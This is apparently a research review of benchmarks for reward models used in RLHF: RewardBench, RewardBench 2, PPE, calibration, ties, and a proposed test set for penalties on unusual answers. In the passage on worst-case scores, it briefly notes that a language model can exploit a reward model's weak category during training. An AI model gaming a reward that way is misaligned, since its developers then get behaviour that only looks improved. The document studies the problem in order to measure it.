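*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for testing reward models. The benchmark, which Wu and colleagues later reworded, has 2,985 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Earlier test sets used ordinary human preferences, and annotators disagreed so often that no reward model could be expected to score above 60% to 70%. Lambert and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which one answer was clearly better, such as a working program and one with a bug.

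*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The sixth part, called Ties, has several correct answers to each question.

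*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers with users' votes from Chatbot Arena. The second has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single model, which a program has checked for correctness. The reward model picks the best of *K* answers, and Frick and colleagues plot how often its choice is correct as *K* rises from 1 to 32. If the curve turns down, the extra answers are giving the reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates.

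Accuracy is the main measure in this field, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes. For a set *S* of prompts *x*, each with a good answer *y⁺* and one or more worse answers *yₖ⁻*, it is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y^+)>\max_k r(x,y^-_k)\Big],\qquad\text{where } q(x,y^+)>\max_k q(x,y^-_k)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *q* is true quality, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The condition on the right requires the good answer to be strictly better than the others. This excludes every comparison between equally good answers, which are the comparisons a novelty penalty concerns. On the remaining pairs, a penalty changes the result only if it is larger than the score gap due to the difference in quality. If a correct answer would normally lead by 2 points, taking off 1 for odd wording leaves accuracy unchanged.

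*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also criticises accuracy, but for counting every mistake as equally harmful when mistakes affect training in different ways.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark by training language models. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a random position in the ranking the rejected one. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in six days on these and three unmodified models.

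The best copy scored 1216 and the original model 1178. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, so training on those reward models apparently did not improve the model.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these results, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 chatbots and compared its ranking with the users' ranking. This system-level test, like those used at WMT, predicted almost nothing. A reward model can rank chatbots well as long as its errors average out over many prompts. But when it is used to train a language model, the reward model has to distinguish between similar answers to one prompt, and each error affects what the language model learns.

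Worst-case scores predicted the Arena results better than averages did. Frick and colleagues split the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, then summarised each reward model by its score in its weakest category, its strongest, or a point between the two. The correlation with the Arena results rose as they moved towards the weakest category and peaked at 0.80. For example, a reward model that is 74% accurate in three categories and 54% in a fourth has a higher average (69%) than one that is 68% accurate in all four, but a language model can exploit the weak category during training.

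With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and choosing the best of many measures inflates the correlation. The reasoning is still plausible, and it applies to novelty. A reward model that is accurate overall could misjudge good but unusual answers, and its average score would not show this. PPE's worst-case score would probably miss it too, because its categories are based on the prompts rather than the answers.

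In a larger check, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. In PPO training, by contrast, reward models suited to the language model gave similarly good results whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark, or anywhere between. Those built on a different model family from the language model often gave poor results, even if their benchmark scores were high. Most of the tests had checkable answers, so a reward model could have discouraged every unusual answer without doing worse on them, as long as the usual answers were correct.

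### Segment-level agreement and the size of differences

Each item in RewardBench 2 compares answers to the same prompt, just as WMT's segment-level test compares translations of the same source. Reward-model testing therefore already has a control that Agrawal and colleagues had to add separately for translation, to remove the credit that metrics get for recognising hard sentences. Gehrmann nevertheless likens RewardBench 2 to a system-level test and calls for more segment-level testing.

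These benchmarks use chosen-and-rejected pairs, which show which answer is better but not by how much. A reward model that scores a slightly better answer 5 points higher therefore gets the same credit as one that scores it 0.1 higher, although those gaps have very different effects in training. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes the measure that WMT adopted for segments in 2026 to take the size of differences into account.

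### Ties

Pairs in which neither answer is better are the most useful for detecting a novelty penalty. WMT's 2025 segment-level measure includes such pairs. Metrics rarely give two translations exactly the same score, so the measure counts differences below a chosen threshold as ties. Tan and Monz tested their metric this way after training it on preferences, as reward models are trained, so the same test would also work for reward models.

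Most tests of reward models discard ties. Frick and colleagues dropped votes in which users declared a tie, and *DualEval* (2026), which combines benchmark results with users' preferences, tested its reward models only on pairs with a clear winner.

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is an exception. It has 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct answers and some wrong ones. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap in score between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones.

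| | Red | Blue | Indigo | Brown (wrong) | Gap among correct answers | Lowest correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Model B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Both models rank brown last, but only model A passes the second check. Model B seems to penalise "indigo" for being a less common answer. Ties can therefore detect a novelty penalty but can't show that novelty is the cause, because a model that scored indigo at 5.0 and red at 3.0 would get the same result.

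Passing the test also doesn't guarantee varied outputs after training. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 for PPO. Under the standard objective with that value, model A's gap of 0.3 between red and indigo would multiply the odds of red over indigo by *e*⁶, or about 400, if training reached the exact optimum.

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading evaluators, whose scores on Ties, the part of RewardBench 2 where questions have several correct answers, range from 67 to 91. The evaluator ranked first overall scores 81 on Ties, lower than those ranked second to fourth. Other researchers often leave Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of instructions for LLM judges, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) both used RewardBench 2 without Ties because questions of this kind did not fit their methods.

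### Calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it gives one of two answers an 80% chance of being better, that answer should be better 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Several recent papers report calibration error for reward models. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), training cut this error on RewardBench from 26.7% to 5.2%. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8% on another benchmark, after using half of the data to fit a curve that converts score gaps into probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* found that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate, but that calibration and accuracy don't always go together.

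Translation metrics are not clearly better calibrated than reward models, since Gehrmann notes that metrics are often poorly calibrated too. "Calibrate" can also mean different things. Tan and Monz use it to mean spreading their metric's scores evenly between 0 and 1, which makes good translations easier to tell apart but doesn't turn the scores into probabilities.

A low overall calibration error can hide a novelty penalty. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident on each of 1,000 pairs. It is right on 82% of the 900 pairs in which the better answer is usual, and on 62% of the 100 in which the better answer is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its calibration error is zero. Researchers would see the problem only if they calculated the error separately for the 100 unusual pairs.

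*Judging with Confidence* trains LLM judges to predict the share of annotators who preferred each answer, rather than a single verdict. If six out of ten annotators prefer the first answer, the target is 0.6. This would suit pairs of equally good answers, for which the right output is close to 0.5.

### Expert raters and reasons

WMT changed its raters after finding that professional translators ranked systems differently from crowd workers. Reward-model benchmarks have not made a similar change. Frick and colleagues avoided expert annotators and LLM judges because they thought these could introduce bias, and instead used votes from 6,120 members of the public. This is reasonable if the aim is a chatbot that the public likes, but some users will miss a subtle error or fail to recognise an unfamiliar proof as correct.

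In RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on whether an answer to a factual question was accurate. This check would miss an error that both models made, and they may be most likely to share errors on unusual answers. Programs checked instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and the researchers verified all the mathematics answers by hand. M-RewardBench does use ratings by human translators, taken from an existing translation dataset. Gehrmann notes that qualified raters are hard to find for long answers.

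MQM also asks translators to mark specific errors. LLM judges can similarly be checked on their reasons as well as their verdicts. In *R-Align* (2026), judges' accuracy on one benchmark correlated at 0.37 with the results of training on their verdicts, while a score that also counts their reasons correlated at 0.95. The gap is partly due to accuracy varying only from 73% to 76%, since a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. The comparison also included judges that the researchers had trained to give better reasons. Still, reasons would be useful evidence of a novelty penalty. If a judge rejects a correct proof because it "doesn't follow the standard method", the reason shows that the judge penalised the unusual method, which a low score alone wouldn't show.

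### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of cases designed to expose particular faults. Tan and Monz used two. The first, ACES, covers 68 kinds of translation error in 146 language pairs. The second contains output from partly trained translation systems, to test whether a metric can tell bad translations from mediocre ones.

Many such sets exist for reward models. RewardBench includes answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt, and reWordBench tests the effect of rewording. Developers replace these tests quickly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well LLM judges check that answers follow instructions, describes RewardBench 2 as already approaching saturation, less than a year after it appeared. By contrast, BLEU has been used for more than twenty years.

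In both fields, though, most challenge sets test whether an evaluator can detect a bad text that looks good. To check for a novelty penalty, researchers need to test evaluators on good texts that look wrong.

### Human confirmation of rankings

WMT treats automatic rankings, such as the one by Kocmi and colleagues, as provisional. In 2025, human ratings greatly changed the order for several language pairs.

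*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a metric that gave translations edited by people an average rank of 1.3, better than any system, but ranked translations that people wrote from scratch at 13.3. The edited translations may be more polished, or the metric may penalise wording that differs from machine output. The two groups also cover partly different languages. The paper says that only human judgements can settle the question, which it leaves to WMT's official evaluation.

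Reward-model benchmarks rarely have such a second stage. Frick and colleagues came closest by having people vote on the trained models, but they call this extremely expensive and could afford it for only nine reward models. Later benchmarks have used cheaper checks. *IF-RewardBench*, for example, compared 15 judges' scores on the benchmark with how well they chose the best of eight answers.

Combining automatic scores with a small number of human ratings could reduce how many human ratings are needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* shows that the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%. A negative correlation also saves ratings, because the method estimates the relationship and corrects for it. The paper tested this on translation, but the mathematics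 would also apply to chatbots.

### Keeping the evaluator out of training

Translation researchers know about metric interference but haven't eliminated it. Kocmi and colleagues included LLM judges in their 2025 ranking partly to reduce it, then found that some participants' reward models used the same judging method. WMT relies mainly on human evaluation to guard against interference.

Reward-model researchers mainly try to keep the test questions separate. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty common benchmarks and removed any overlap. Frick and colleagues can replace their votes with new ones from Chatbot Arena. But different questions don't guarantee independent judgement. Gehrmann points out that automatic evaluators often produce the preference data used to train reward models, and that developers pay little attention to which evaluators they use. If an LLM judge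 labels the training data and a similar judge grades the trained chatbot, both may penalise unusual answers, and a chatbot that has learned to avoid them will look improved. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but not to merge, because if both relied on the same few evaluators, there would be no independent way to check them.

### Where the comparison fails

The source text fixes what a translation should mean, so translators who disagree about style can usually still agree on whether a sentence says that the minister resigned before or after the vote. A request for a birthday poem has no such standard, and one person's favourite poem may be another's least favourite. If so, an evaluator has no single *q*(*x*, *y*) to estimate, and calling two poems "equally good" is meaningful only if we specify for whom.

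*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of choosing the best of several answers and 0.37 with those of PPO training. Two comparable benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or less. All of these figures are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

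Reward models also encode a developer's policy. In RewardBench's safety section, the chosen answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and the chosen answer to a harmless question that only sounds dangerous is a helpful reply. Another developer might reasonably refuse different requests. Gehrmann therefore doubts that general benchmarks can compare reward models built for different organisations, and argues that developers should publish the policies behind their reward models. Developers can also want different styles. A bank may want its customer-service chatbot to give plain, predictable answers, and a reward model that gives a witty answer a lower score is then working as intended. The same penalty would be a fault if the reward model were used to train a writing assistant.

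How useful a reward model is also depends on the language model it trains, as Malik and colleagues found when the two came from different model families. A translation metric can rank systems from many developers on one scale, so a leaderboard of metrics is more informative than one of reward models.

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by using checkable rewards. If a program runs the code or compares the final answer with the correct one, an unfamiliar method is not penalised. A small penalty for unusual formatting can remain, because a checker written to accept "1/2" may reject "0.5". Malik and colleagues checked their mathematics items by hand because extracting answers automatically is unreliable. Checkable rewards also do not measure whether an explanation is clear or a story is good.

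### A test set for novelty penalties

No existing benchmark consists of usual and unusual answers that experts have matched for quality. Such a benchmark could combine the best features of the tests above, with four answers to each prompt: a good usual one, a good unusual one, and a flawed version of each containing the same mistake. The flawed versions are needed to distinguish a uniform penalty on unusual answers from shrinkage of their scores towards the average. The table shows scores from three invented evaluators.

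| Evaluator | Good, usual | Good, unusual | Flawed, usual | Flawed, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uniform penalty | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shrinkage | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

All three evaluators score both good answers above both flawed ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would give each of them 100%. The penalty for unusual wording is the difference between the two good answers' scores. Reward models use different scales, so researchers should divide this difference by the amount the flaw lowers the score when the wording is usual, which is 2.0 here. For the second evaluator, unusual wording lowers the score half as much as a real mistake does. Researchers should report the flawed pairs separately, because averaging all the pairs would make the third evaluator look unbiased.

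The prompts should come from several fields where experts can judge quality. In literary translation, a phrase can be translated faithfully either literally or with a creative shift. In mathematics, a theorem may have both a textbook proof and a correct proof that uses an unfamiliar method. For fiction or advice, the prompt would have to state the purpose and audience so that raters and evaluators apply the same standard.

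Each expert should see only one answer to a prompt, so that the usual answer doesn't make the unusual one look strange. Researchers can guard against noisy ratings by matching the answers on one set of ratings and then collecting a second set from other experts. If the unusual answers get lower ratings than the usual ones in the second set, the matching has failed.

Researchers should also measure how unusual each answer is in all three senses, as far as public training data allows, to see which kind of unusualness lowers its score.

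About 195 pairs in each field would give an 80% chance of detecting an evaluator that favours the usual answer 60% of the time. With 102 pairs, the number of questions in Ties, the chance is about 50%. The results should include the score for the worst field as well as the average, and part of the set should stay private so that developers can't train on it.

A rough pilot could begin with the Ties questions, which already have several correct answers each. Researchers would calculate how probable each correct answer is under a base model and check whether the reward models' scores fall as the answers become less probable. Short factual answers are very different from original writing, but their correctness is not in dispute, and the pilot would need no new human ratings.
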